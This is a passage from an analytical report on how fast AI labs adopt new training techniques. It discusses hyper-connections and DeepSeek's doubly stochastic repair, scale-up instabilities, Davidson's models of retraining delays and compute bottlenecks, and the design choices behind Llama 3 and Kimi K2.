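Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, widened this single path into several parallel copies, called streams, and usually used four. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the streams as its input and adds its output to every stream, with a separate weight for each. A small learned matrix also mixes the streams at every step. In symbols,

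X ← H X + w · F(r · X)

where *X* holds the streams, *F* is the layer, *r* and *w* are the reading and writing weights, and *H* is the mixing matrix, which has four rows and four columns. With one stream and every weight set to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection. In the version that worked best, the model computes the weights afresh for each token. The layers themselves stay the same size, so a model with 1.18 billion parameters gains only about 394,000 more.

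The ByteDance team trained three kinds of model on 500 billion tokens each:

| Model | Layers | Reduction in error on unseen text | Average benchmark score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 16 | 0.030 | 62.5, 63.8 |
| Dense, 7 billion | 32 | 0.022 | 70.1, 71.0 |
| Mixture of experts, 7 billion (1.3 billion active) | 16 | 0.028 | 61.4, 63.7 |

With hyper-connections, the mixture-of-experts model learned 1.8 times as fast as its baseline. Training also looked more stable. The ordinary 7-billion-parameter model had frequent jumps in error, and the version with hyper-connections had none.

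### Small growth, many layers

Nothing in the original design keeps the mixing matrix from making the signal larger. Suppose there are two streams, and each keeps all of its own signal and takes on a tenth of the other's:

```
H = | 1.0  0.1 |        H × H = | 1.01  0.20 |
    | 0.1  1.0 |                | 0.20  1.01 |
```

If both streams start at 1, they reach 1.1 after one step and 1.21 after two. Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part has its own mixing step, so a 30-layer model multiplies 60 of these matrices together. Three of the depths below are those of DeepSeek's test models, and the last is that of the largest DeepSeek-V4 model:

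| Layers | Mixing steps | Signal after 5% growth per step | Signal after 10% growth per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 24 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 18 | 36 | 5.8 times | 31 times |
| 30 | 60 | 19 times | 304 times |
| 61 | 122 | 385 times | 112,000 times |

The gradients travel back through the same matrices, so they grow too. Shrinking is just as harmful. A signal that loses 10% at each step has less than 0.2% of its strength left after 60 steps.

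### DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter test

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary residual connections, hyper-connections and DeepSeek's repaired hyper-connections in a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active for each token. With plain hyper-connections, the error surged around step 12,000 of 50,000 in training, and the gradients became unstable at about the same time. The team multiplied the model's mixing matrices together across its layers and found that the product could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000. Growth of about 14% per matrix would be enough to produce that.

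The 27-billion-parameter training run still finished, and the model with plain hyper-connections beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks, scoring 53.2 against 46.7 on a test of school mathematics, for example. The test was therefore a warning, and the table above shows why a laboratory planning a model with twice as many layers would take it seriously.

Compounding across layers cannot fully explain the jumps in error, though. ByteDance's dense 7-billion-parameter model had 32 layers, two more than DeepSeek's, and used about three times as much training compute, yet Zhu and colleagues saw no jumps. DeepSeek's model also differed in its data, learning rate and attention design, among other things. It was a mixture of experts with 30 layers, whereas ByteDance's mixture-of-experts model had only 16. Neither team varied these factors one at a time, but later evidence suggests that the expert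 layers matter.

### Making every row and column add up to one

DeepSeek's repair restricts *H* to doubly stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. For two streams, such a matrix might look like this:

```
D = | 0.9  0.1 |        D × D = | 0.82  0.18 |
    | 0.1  0.9 |                | 0.18  0.82 |
```

Each stream becomes a weighted average of the old ones. If the streams hold 3 and 1, they become 2.8 and 1.2, and the total is still 4. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal at any depth. This can be proved without a training run.

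The model learns unrestricted numbers, which the software converts with a method that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp published in 1967. The software makes every entry positive, then repeatedly divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. For a matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), the columns add up to 0.90 and 1.10 after one round and to 0.99 and 1.01 after two. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, so the result is only approximately doubly stochastic. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the largest amplification across all the layers fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6.

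The repaired model's final error was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and it beat plain hyper-connections on seven of the eight benchmarks. Xie and colleagues also compared the repaired and ordinary designs at 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that the repaired design's advantage shrank only slightly as compute grew.

With four streams, the GPUs also have to move much more data. The team wrote GPU code that combines several operations into one pass over memory, recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them, and overlapped the extra traffic between GPUs with computation. With these changes, the repaired design added 6.7% to training time.

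Little in the repair was new. The algorithm was almost 60 years old, and researchers had known since 2016 that an undisturbed path through the network keeps training stable. An agent that noticed the growth could plausibly have proposed the same constraint within days. The public record doesn't show when DeepSeek first saw the fault, so the company may already have had a fix for much of the 15 months between the two papers.

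### New instability in DeepSeek-V4

Both DeepSeek-V4 models use the repaired design with four streams and 20 rounds of rescaling. DeepSeek trained the larger model, which has 61 layers, on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* repeats that plain hyper-connections often became unstable with many stacked layers.

*On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin et al., 2026) also counts GLM-5 among the adopters. GLM-5 came out in February 2026, which would shorten the lag to 17 months. But Zhipu AI would then have had to choose the design around the time DeepSeek's paper appeared, or earlier.

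Even with the repair, the error jumped repeatedly during DeepSeek-V4's training. Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model restored training for a while, but the jumps returned. The developers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, and the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make these values worse. They stabilised training by separating that mechanism's updates from those of the rest of the network and by limiting the extreme values directly. They wrote that they do not fully understand why these techniques work.

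DeepSeek's published tests had shown no such problem, but its 27-billion-parameter runs each used only about 1/1,500 of the final run's compute. The company mentions larger internal tests without giving their sizes. DeepSeek therefore did part of its at-scale verification in the final run, where a fault wastes the most compute.

### Was the mixing necessary?

Zhang and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, published their study in November 2026. They tested the parts of hyper-connections separately in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

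| Reading and writing weights | Mixing between streams | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | None | 52.4 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Unrestricted | 56.0 |
| Learned | None | 55.4 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (DeepSeek's repair) | 55.0 |
| Learned | Unrestricted | 56.2 |

Differences of a point or less may be noise. Unrestricted mixing alone helps a great deal, but doubly stochastic mixing alone does almost nothing. The constraint that made mixing safe seems also to have removed most of its benefit. The repaired design still works well because the learned reading and writing weights provide a similar gain without any mixing. Zhang and colleagues credit an earlier paper for the finding that removing the mixing does little harm, and Tencent has already released a preview model, Hy4, without mixing.

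DeepSeek could have found this with a small test. The design has three learned parts (mixing, reading weights and writing weights), which can be turned on or off in eight combinations. Xie and colleagues reported four of them. They turned on mixing first, which produced 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in error, and then added the other two parts, so they concluded that mixing mattered most. They did not report a version with the weights but no mixing. Agents are already good at running all the combinations in a grid like this. If DeepSeek had tested the weights without mixing, it might have avoided the rescaling algorithm and some of the custom GPU code.

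Other groups have tried to improve the mixing instead. In *mHC-lite*, Yang and Gao (2026) found that the small errors left after 20 rounds can build up through the layers. They construct the matrix as a weighted average of permutations (matrices that only reorder the streams), which makes it exactly doubly stochastic and requires no special GPU code. According to *cmHC* (2026), the learned matrices often come so close to leaving the streams unchanged that the streams barely interact, but too much mixing makes the streams alike. The matrix *D* above mixes too much. After ten steps, each stream would consist of 55% of its own original signal and 45% of the other's.

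Zhang and colleagues propose SimpleHC, which drops the mixing and computes the weights for four steps at once, so the GPUs read and write the streams less often. At the largest width they tested, SimpleHC added 2.4% to training time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's version. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the two designs reached the same error and nearly the same average score. Zhang's team has an interest in showing that its design is better, but it has released its code, so other laboratories can easily check these claims.

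### Reproducing large-model faults in small models

Laboratories could already look for such faults in small models before hyper-connections existed. Large models sometimes become unstable under settings that work well for small ones, and few researchers had the resources to study this. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced two known faults in small models by raising the learning rate. One was the growth of attention scores that later troubled Kimi K2. Remedies that worked in large models worked equally well in the small ones. In two cases, the team could also predict an instability before it appeared by tracking how the size of a model's internal signals and gradients changed with scale.

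A similar calculation might have revealed the problem in hyper-connections. A researcher could train a 12-layer model, multiply its mixing matrices together and extrapolate to deeper models. If the product amplified the signal by a factor of 8, the same growth per step would give a factor of about 180 in a 30-layer model and about 39,000 in a 61-layer one. The calculation needs almost no compute beyond the small run. However, a deeper model may learn different matrices, and Zhang and colleagues, who measured similar quantities, caution that large values alone do not establish that training will be unstable.

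Zhang's team also ran a newer version of the learning-rate test, training 64-layer models with 230 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, at ten times the usual learning rate. The gradients in DeepSeek's repaired design spiked to about 1.9 million, while the two versions without mixing stayed stable. The first extreme values came from an expert layer, which turned an input with a typical size of 0.3 into an output of about 23,000. That matches the source of the trouble in DeepSeek-V4.

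The mixing then amplified the signal further. In one case, 20 rounds of rescaling had left rows that added up to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 each, and the signal grew by another 38%. The proof that mixing cannot amplify a signal holds only for an exactly doubly stochastic matrix, and under stress the software did not produce one. The gradients also grew along a path that the proof does not cover, which exists because the mixing matrix depends on the signal. The team could not tell whether this gradient growth came from the mathematics or from rounding.

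Such a stress test can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek finished training its trillion-parameter model with the repaired design, using a normal learning rate and extra safeguards. A laboratory that rejected every technique that failed at ten times the normal rate would lose some good ones. The test is probably more useful for comparing designs and finding where each one breaks than for predicting whether a particular run will fail. It explained a fault in the expert layers that DeepSeek-V4's developers had described five months earlier, and it has yet to predict a new one.

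### The price of a large test

DeepSeek published enough detail to estimate the compute its scaling ladder needed. The figures below use the same rule and the same assumed GPU speed as the estimate for Kimi K2:

| Run | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Time on 256 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 39 billion | 115 | 27 minutes |
| 9 billion | 105 billion | 830 | 3 hours |
| 27 billion | 262 billion | 5,200 | 20 hours |
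| 3 billion, long run | 1.05 trillion | 3,100 | 12 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4, largest model | 33 trillion | 7.7 million | 3.4 years |

On 10,000 GPUs, the last run would take about 32 days. The published tests, including the ordinary models trained for comparison, add up to about 23,500 GPU-hours, or 0.3% of that run. Plain hyper-connections failed a quarter of the way through the 27-billion-parameter run, after about five hours on 256 GPUs. Computing time therefore accounts for almost none of the 15 months between the two papers.

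In the invented timetable, verification at scale takes three months of computing and no work by researchers. But the published hyper-connections runs were short, and researchers did most of the work between them, when they noticed the surge, traced it to the matrices, chose a constraint and wrote fast GPU code for it. Automated researchers could shorten those steps a great deal. Better theory would also save some runs, because a design whose mixing provably cannot amplify the signal needs no test for that fault. A design with no mixing is safer still, because it doesn't depend on how accurately the software enforces a constraint.

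Neither theory nor small tests covered the fault in DeepSeek-V4's expert layers, and a test large enough to have a good chance of finding such a fault takes a lot of compute. A test using 1% of the final run's compute would need 77,000 GPU-hours, or about a day and a half on 2,048 GPUs, and one using 10% would take 16 days. A laboratory could instead train the full-size model on the first 5% of its text, which would take eight days on the same GPUs, but this would miss a surge like the one in plain hyper-connections, which came 24% of the way through training.

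A laboratory that cannot test everything at full size will find some faults during the final run, when the speed of its researchers matters most. If 10,000 GPUs sit idle for a day while a team works out why the error keeps jumping, 240,000 GPU-hours are lost, ten times the total used in all of DeepSeek's published tests of hyper-connections.

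## What training time and experiment compute limit

Agents that write code and run tests still need chips for those tests, and most changes to a model's design have to wait for a new pretraining run. In spring 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worked through a simple model of each limit to study a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Although his models describe the overall pace of progress and adoption lag concerns one technique at a time, training time and compute constrain both.

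### Six doublings instead of five

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), Davidson counts progress in software doublings, each of which halves the compute needed to train an equally capable model. Better models speed up research, but new ideas get harder to find, so the pace of progress doubles only after several software doublings. His median estimate is five doublings, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

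Those five doublings halve the time it takes to find the next set of improvements, but they don't shorten the training run that puts the improvements into a model. To halve that as well, the laboratory can use a sixth doubling for speed. It trains a model of the same capability with half the compute, which takes half as long on the same chips. Suppose a laboratory spends 12 months finding improvements and then three months training:

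| | Finding improvements | Retraining | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months |
| After five doublings | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| After a sixth, used for speed | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Retraining therefore raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress from five to six, or by 20%. The percentage increase is much larger if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one software doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would double that number to two.

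The argument assumes that research and training happen one after the other. It probably overstates the delay in this respect because, as Davidson acknowledges, researchers keep working while a model trains. It also assumes that laboratories can keep shortening training by spreading it across enough chips. If they can't, retraining could slow progress much more.

### When the first run takes 100 days

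Davidson's second calculation, a spreadsheet, gives a much longer delay. It begins just after a laboratory has trained an AI system that can do all AI research, in a 100-day run of 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. The laboratory then uses the chips from that run to improve the system.

In the version without retraining, all of these chips search for better algorithms, and every discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the version with retraining, half of the chips search and the other half keep training the system, which improves only as the new training accumulates. In his main example, software would double every 35 days, roughly ten times the pace of 2025, if the amount of AI labour stayed at its starting level.

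In both versions the equations eventually send capabilities to infinity. Real systems would reach some other limit first, but the time to infinity is a convenient way to compare them:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

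The delay is longest early on, because new training at first adds little to the 100 days already done. After 60 days of further work, the system's total training, adjusted for better algorithms, is 1.6 times its starting level. Davidson's table puts it at 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days, although his text gives 100 times for the last figure.

The estimates of a 20% and a 200% retraining penalty differ because they assume different run lengths when AI systems take over the research. The first assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up, so runs are already short by then. The second, from the spreadsheet, assumes that a run still takes 100 days when software is improving ten times as fast as in 2025. Starting from a 30-day run instead reduces the slowdown from about threefold to twofold. The spreadsheet also assumes that half the research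 chips are moved to retraining.

Forethought labels this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The spreadsheet assumes that a laboratory can keep training the same system as its algorithms improve, but some changes, such as a new attention layer, are hard to make to a half-trained model. The delay in adopting such changes is probably longer than the spreadsheet implies.

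### Why faster progress favours shorter runs

A simple calculation suggests that laboratories would shorten their runs before such a moment arrived. Suppose a laboratory needs a new model in 100 days and must fix all its techniques when training starts. If it trains for *r* days and algorithms double in efficiency every *D* days, the training is worth

r × 2^((100 − r)/D)

days at today's efficiency. At Davidson's figure for 2025, *D* is about 300 days. Training for the whole 100 days gives 100, while waiting 70 days and training for 30 gives only 35. If algorithms double every 30 days, the same 30-day run gives 151. The best choice is then a run of about 43 days, which gives 160 even if the chips sit idle for the first 57.

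The calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however the chips are used. In general, the best run length is then about 1.4 times the doubling time, so faster research gives laboratories a reason to shorten their training runs.

Shorter training runs would reduce both the wait for the next run to start and the time that run takes. If a laboratory starts each run when the last one ends, a technique that becomes ready at a random time waits half a run on average, then a full run for the model to finish training. The total averages 150 days with 100-day runs and 45 days with 30-day runs.

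### Techniques that need not wait for a run

Some techniques can improve a model that already exists. Davidson's examples are better prompting, better use of tools, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits so that it runs more cheaply. He thinks fine-tuning may belong with them. Adding the cases from earlier sections gives this division:

| Where the change enters | Examples | What it waits for |
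|---|---|---|
| New pretraining run | Hyper-connections, Muon, a new way of filtering data | The start of the next run |
| Extra pretraining of a finished model | Converting T5 to grouped-query attention | Spare compute, 5% of the original steps in that case |
| Post-training | SDPO | The next round of post-training, which can reuse an existing model |
| Training or inference software | A faster kernel, quantization | Tests that the output is still good enough |
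| Tools and prompts | A better search tool | Almost nothing |

Training methods can sometimes change during a run. DeepSeek's engineers changed how DeepSeek-V4 trained partway through its run because the run would otherwise have failed. A laboratory could in principle switch optimizers midway too, but few would take that risk for a gain they could get in the next run.

In the invented timetable, a technique that can skip the final three-month wait arrives in nine months instead of 12. Researchers who worked instantly would halve that to 4.5 months, a larger share than they would save for a technique that has to wait. Automated researchers should therefore shorten the lag most, proportionally, for post-training methods, software and tools, which can skip the wait.

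Davidson left these improvements out of his retraining models, and he thinks large enough gains from them could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch. How large those gains can be depends on the underlying model. The Decoder reported that in July 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next generation of frontier models needed "much larger base models", meaning a new and bigger pretraining run.

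### Run lengths and release dates in 2026

AI labs publish little about how long their training runs take. Davidson (2025) gives about three months for training a leading model and one to two years between such models. Kimi K2's training run may have taken about seven weeks.

Google has given more dates than most AI developers. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai unveils strong Q2 results as Google pushes back against AI* reported that Pichai told investors on 22 July 2026 that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. The first Gemini 4 model, Argon, came out about 12 weeks later. Those weeks include the rest of pretraining, then post-training and testing. In *Sundar Pichai*, Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google took longer over Argon than over its other models because of Argon's capabilities. The pretraining run itself could have taken well under 12 weeks,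 or more than 12 if it began long before the July call.

Labs release models much more often than they do training runs of that size. NTV's *Google yapay zeka yarışında geriye mi düşüyor?* (2026) reported in July that Google planned to release Gemini 4 models almost monthly, and Google announced the second, Carbon, two weeks after Argon. Two weeks is far too short to pretrain a frontier model, so the two must share a run or come from runs that overlapped. Opportunities to introduce a new attention design may therefore be months apart, even if releases are almost monthly.

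When he announced Carbon on 28 October, Pichai said that AI was now helping Google train and release models faster, according to a partly machine-translated Chinese transcript on the portal NetEase, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026). His exact words may differ. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) quotes his next sentence in English: "I would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI." RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

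Pichai gave no figure for the effect on training. He did say that the Chrome, advertising and search teams had used Argon to deliver 35% more code with 30% fewer errors over a few weeks, but those teams build products, and more code does not make a training run shorter. He was also speaking to investors. In an interview that month, reported in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he described agents working alongside researchers and said that the industry was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". Neither remark shows how much shorter Google's training runs have become.

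### Compute and labour as partial substitutes

The second limit is experiment compute. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson examines it with a formula that economists use for factories, the constant elasticity of substitution production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is compute and *L* is research labour, including the work of AI systems. The weight α sets how much compute counts relative to labour, and Davidson sets it to one half. The parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, compute and labour are complements, so even unlimited labour cannot make up for limited compute.

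To find the ceiling, set today's compute and labour to 1, which makes the pace 1 as well. Then keep compute at 1 and let labour grow. With ρ = −0.2, the term L^ρ is one divided by the fifth root of *L*, which shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Only the compute term remains:

Y → 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^(−5) = 32

An unlimited number of perfect researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as today, and no faster. The ceiling moves a great deal with ρ:

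| ρ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |

The top row is Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. ρ is hard to measure because, in the column for ten times the labour, the pace differs by only about 30% between ρ = −0.4 and ρ = 0, which is easy to lose in noisy data. Yet the pace has a ceiling below 6 if ρ is −0.4 and no ceiling if ρ is 0.

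The ceiling also depends on the weights on compute and labour, which Davidson holds fixed. With ρ at −0.2, raising the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the ceiling from 32 to 6, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to about 400. With equal weights, a laboratory would need about 14,000 times as much labour to get even halfway to the ceiling of 32.

### Are the inputs complements?

In a post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI argued that with complementary inputs, a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute ran short. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research, and relied instead on evidence from other industries, where labour and capital are often complements, and on one study of US manufacturing whose result corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch wrote that this would end the acceleration before software efficiency had improved tenfold.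 Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but his own version of the argument gives a ceiling of about 6.

Davidson heard from others that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100. He considers these estimates a weak guide to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems could be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

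Davidson also objects to treating compute as fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, and that these do not become more plentiful as those runs grow. Davidson answers that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow as a result. That is a good point but not a clean test, since laboratories also hired many more researchers over those years.

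His most important arguments are that there are many ways to improve AI. He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible because capable researchers could do so much by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early and optimising every layer of software. This relies on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe in a low ceiling. He adds that a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that uses little compute, so the route least limited by compute should determine how fast AI improves.

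That last argument applies much better to general progress than to adoption lag. A lab without enough chips to test a new optimizer can work on prompts instead, and its models will keep improving, but the optimizer test is still delayed.

Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He says the exact value within that range matters little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude, though in the table the pace already differs threefold at 1,000 times the labour. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. He is not sure he disagrees with Epoch about the outcome.

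### Two estimates from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily AI laboratories substitute compute for labour. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and GPU prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If laboratories responded by buying much more compute per employee, they were probably using it in place of labour.

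The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this response. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1, in which case there is no ceiling, and complements when it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted compute directly, and at −0.10 when they counted how many experiments the size of the laboratory's largest training runs it could support. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

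A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same purchases can support both results. Over some years, the price of compute relative to wages falls tenfold, and the laboratory uses 380 times as much research compute per employee, which implies a σ of 2.58. Over the same years, its largest training runs grow 1,000-fold, so one experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much relative to wages as before. The laboratory cuts the number it runs per employee by a factor of only 2.6, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

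Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The estimate that includes training run size has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu knew the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when research used a third as much as training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much.

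The staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu report that both results held up in their robustness checks. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes.

The two estimates may describe different stages of adoption. Testing whether a new layer helps a small model takes only some compute, and a thoughtful researcher can manage with less. Verifying a technique at scale takes experiments near the size of the final run, such as the one that exposed Kimi K2's exploding attention scores, and extra researchers cannot replace those unless they find a smaller test that reveals the same fault. Whitfill and Wu's second model represents this with *x*, the number of useful experiments a laboratory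 gets from the compute of one full-size run. They treat *x* as constant, which is reasonable for 2014 to 2024, but automated researchers might change it.

### Getting more from the same chips

Automated researchers can't add chips quickly. Pichai told Big Technology that Google's compute in 2026 reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry wishes they had planned for twice as much. Google can reallocate some of its compute, and he said that its cloud business gives up short-term revenue to support frontier AI development. A laboratory could move chips from serving customers to running experiments, but only as far as it is willing to turn customers away.

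Researchers can, however, get more out of each chip, and in the substitution formula this raises the pace of research much more than adding researchers does. With ρ = −0.2, a laboratory that has 1,000 times as much labour as today works 10 times as fast. Ten times more labour would raise that to 15 times. If its researchers instead made every experiment use a tenth of the compute, the effect would be the same as having ten times the compute. The pace would rise to 60 times today's, and the ceiling would rise from 32 to 320 times. This holds only if the experiments that use less compute are as informative as the original ones.

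Smaller tests could expose some faults, such as the growth in hyper-connections, which a calculation on a small model might have revealed. A laboratory that learned to trust tests at 0.1% of a final run's compute instead of 1% could test ten techniques with the compute it now uses to test one. But nobody has shown that a test of either size would have caught the extreme values in DeepSeek-V4's expert layers.

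On present evidence, choosing experiments better would bring a more modest gain. Screening Narang's techniques with a forecaster that is right 64% of the time would cut the number of tests per success to about five, which is like having 1.7 times the compute, but it would also screen out some good techniques.

More efficient training shortens runs only if the laboratory chooses to use it that way. If agents find a way to train with a quarter less compute, the laboratory can finish a 100-day run in 75 days, or it can keep the 100 days and train a model with a third more effective compute. Google's search for much larger base models suggests that laboratories under competitive pressure will often choose the second option. A technique that has just missed a run would wait 25 days less for the next one under the first option, but as long as before under the second.

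## Why Llama 3 and Kimi K2 kept proven designs

A lab that has enough compute to test a technique and is about to start a training run may still leave the technique out because a failure would cost too much. Outsiders seldom learn about these decisions, but Meta and Moonshot AI have both explained some of theirs, and OpenAI has described how it prepared for a riskier run.

### Meta's dense model

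A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its experts. Meta has built both kinds at nearly the same size. The largest Llama 3, released in July 2024, is dense and has 405 billion parameters. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so it needs about 1/24 as much arithmetic per token as the largest Llama 3.

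Mixtures of experts were already well known when Meta designed Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cites a 2017 paper on them by Shazeer and colleagues and lists recent models that used them, but Meta chose a dense design "to maximize training stability". In post-training, the team avoided more complex kinds of reinforcement learning because it considered them less stable and harder to scale. It had tried more complex designs and training methods in preliminary experiments, and judged that their benefits did not outweigh the added complexity.

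The training run was large enough to justify caution. Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. At the speed Meta reported for that many GPUs, this would take 67 days without a pause, or about 75 days if the GPUs did useful training 90% of the time. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, 75 days would cost about $88 million.

A familiar design also made the result easier to predict. To choose the model's size, the team trained many small models, each with at most 1/3,800 of the final run's compute, and extrapolated from them. Its forecast of the large model's score on a reasoning benchmark was only slightly too low. Extrapolating that far is safer for a design that has behaved consistently at many sizes.

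During one 54-day period, the Llama 3 training run stopped 466 times. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software restarted the run after nearly all of them, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times. The learning itself was smooth, with few jumps in error. This fits Meta's reason for choosing a dense model but doesn't confirm it, because there was no mixture-of-experts model of the same size for comparison.

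Nine months later, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced the company's first mixture-of-experts models, which it said reach higher quality for the same training compute. Meta also moved to reinforcement learning in post-training, having found that simpler methods could leave a model too constrained to improve. It did not say whether it still worried about stability. The largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, was still training on 32,000 GPUs when Meta announced the models. According to *llama 4*, a commentator's notes, Meta dropped Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. No public evidence links that failure to the mixture-of-experts design.

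Llama 4 came eight years after the 2017 paper, but risk aversion explains only a small part of that delay, because Meta is on record as declining the technique for just one model generation.

### Moonshot's limit of two big changes

Moonshot, by contrast, adopted a new optimizer, Muon, for Kimi K2's trillion-parameter run. But it kept nearly the whole architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek had already trained at large scale. Shaowei Liu, an engineer who worked on Kimi K2's infrastructure, explained in a blog post after the release that the company had tested many alternative architectures on small models before training, and the best only matched DeepSeek-V3's. Muon and the larger model size were already two major unknowns, so the team did not want to add "an unverified third variable". In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Bai and colleagues likewise attribute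 the architecture to experiments on how performance changes with scale.

This limit makes sense because the risks compound. If each unproven change has an 80% chance of working, two changes both work 64% of the time, and three all work only 51% of the time. A third change also raises the number of pairs that could interfere from one to three. Muon did interfere with the compressed attention that Moonshot took from DeepSeek, and Moonshot had to write a special clipping rule to control the interference.

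Moonshot did change four numbers in the DeepSeek design. The two most important changes were raising the number of experts in each layer from 256 to 384 and halving the number of attention heads to 64. The extra experts lowered the model's error but added about 2.5 GB of parameters for each GPU to read when generating text. Halving the heads saved about 5 GB and, in ablations, hurt the model much less than the extra experts helped it. Shaowei Liu wrote that DeepSeek-V3's running costs were about the most the company could afford. The engineers could calculate in advance how each adjustment would affect running costs, which they could not have done as reliably for an untried architecture.

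His account explains how the model is served better than how it was trained, and he joked that his colleagues would correct him. But Moonshot's later choices suggest that it was not generally averse to new designs. The model's successor, Kimi K3, whose parameters the company released in July 2026, uses Moonshot's own attention design, Kimi Delta Attention, in 69 of its 93 layers, according to *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot had tried the design in a 48-billion-parameter model before using it in this 2.8-trillion-parameter one. The Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* puts Moonshot's reported gain in overall scaling efficiency over the previous generation at about 2.5-fold. That figure combines changes to the architecture, the training methods and the data, so the new attention design's share is unknown.

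### A year of test runs for GPT-4.5

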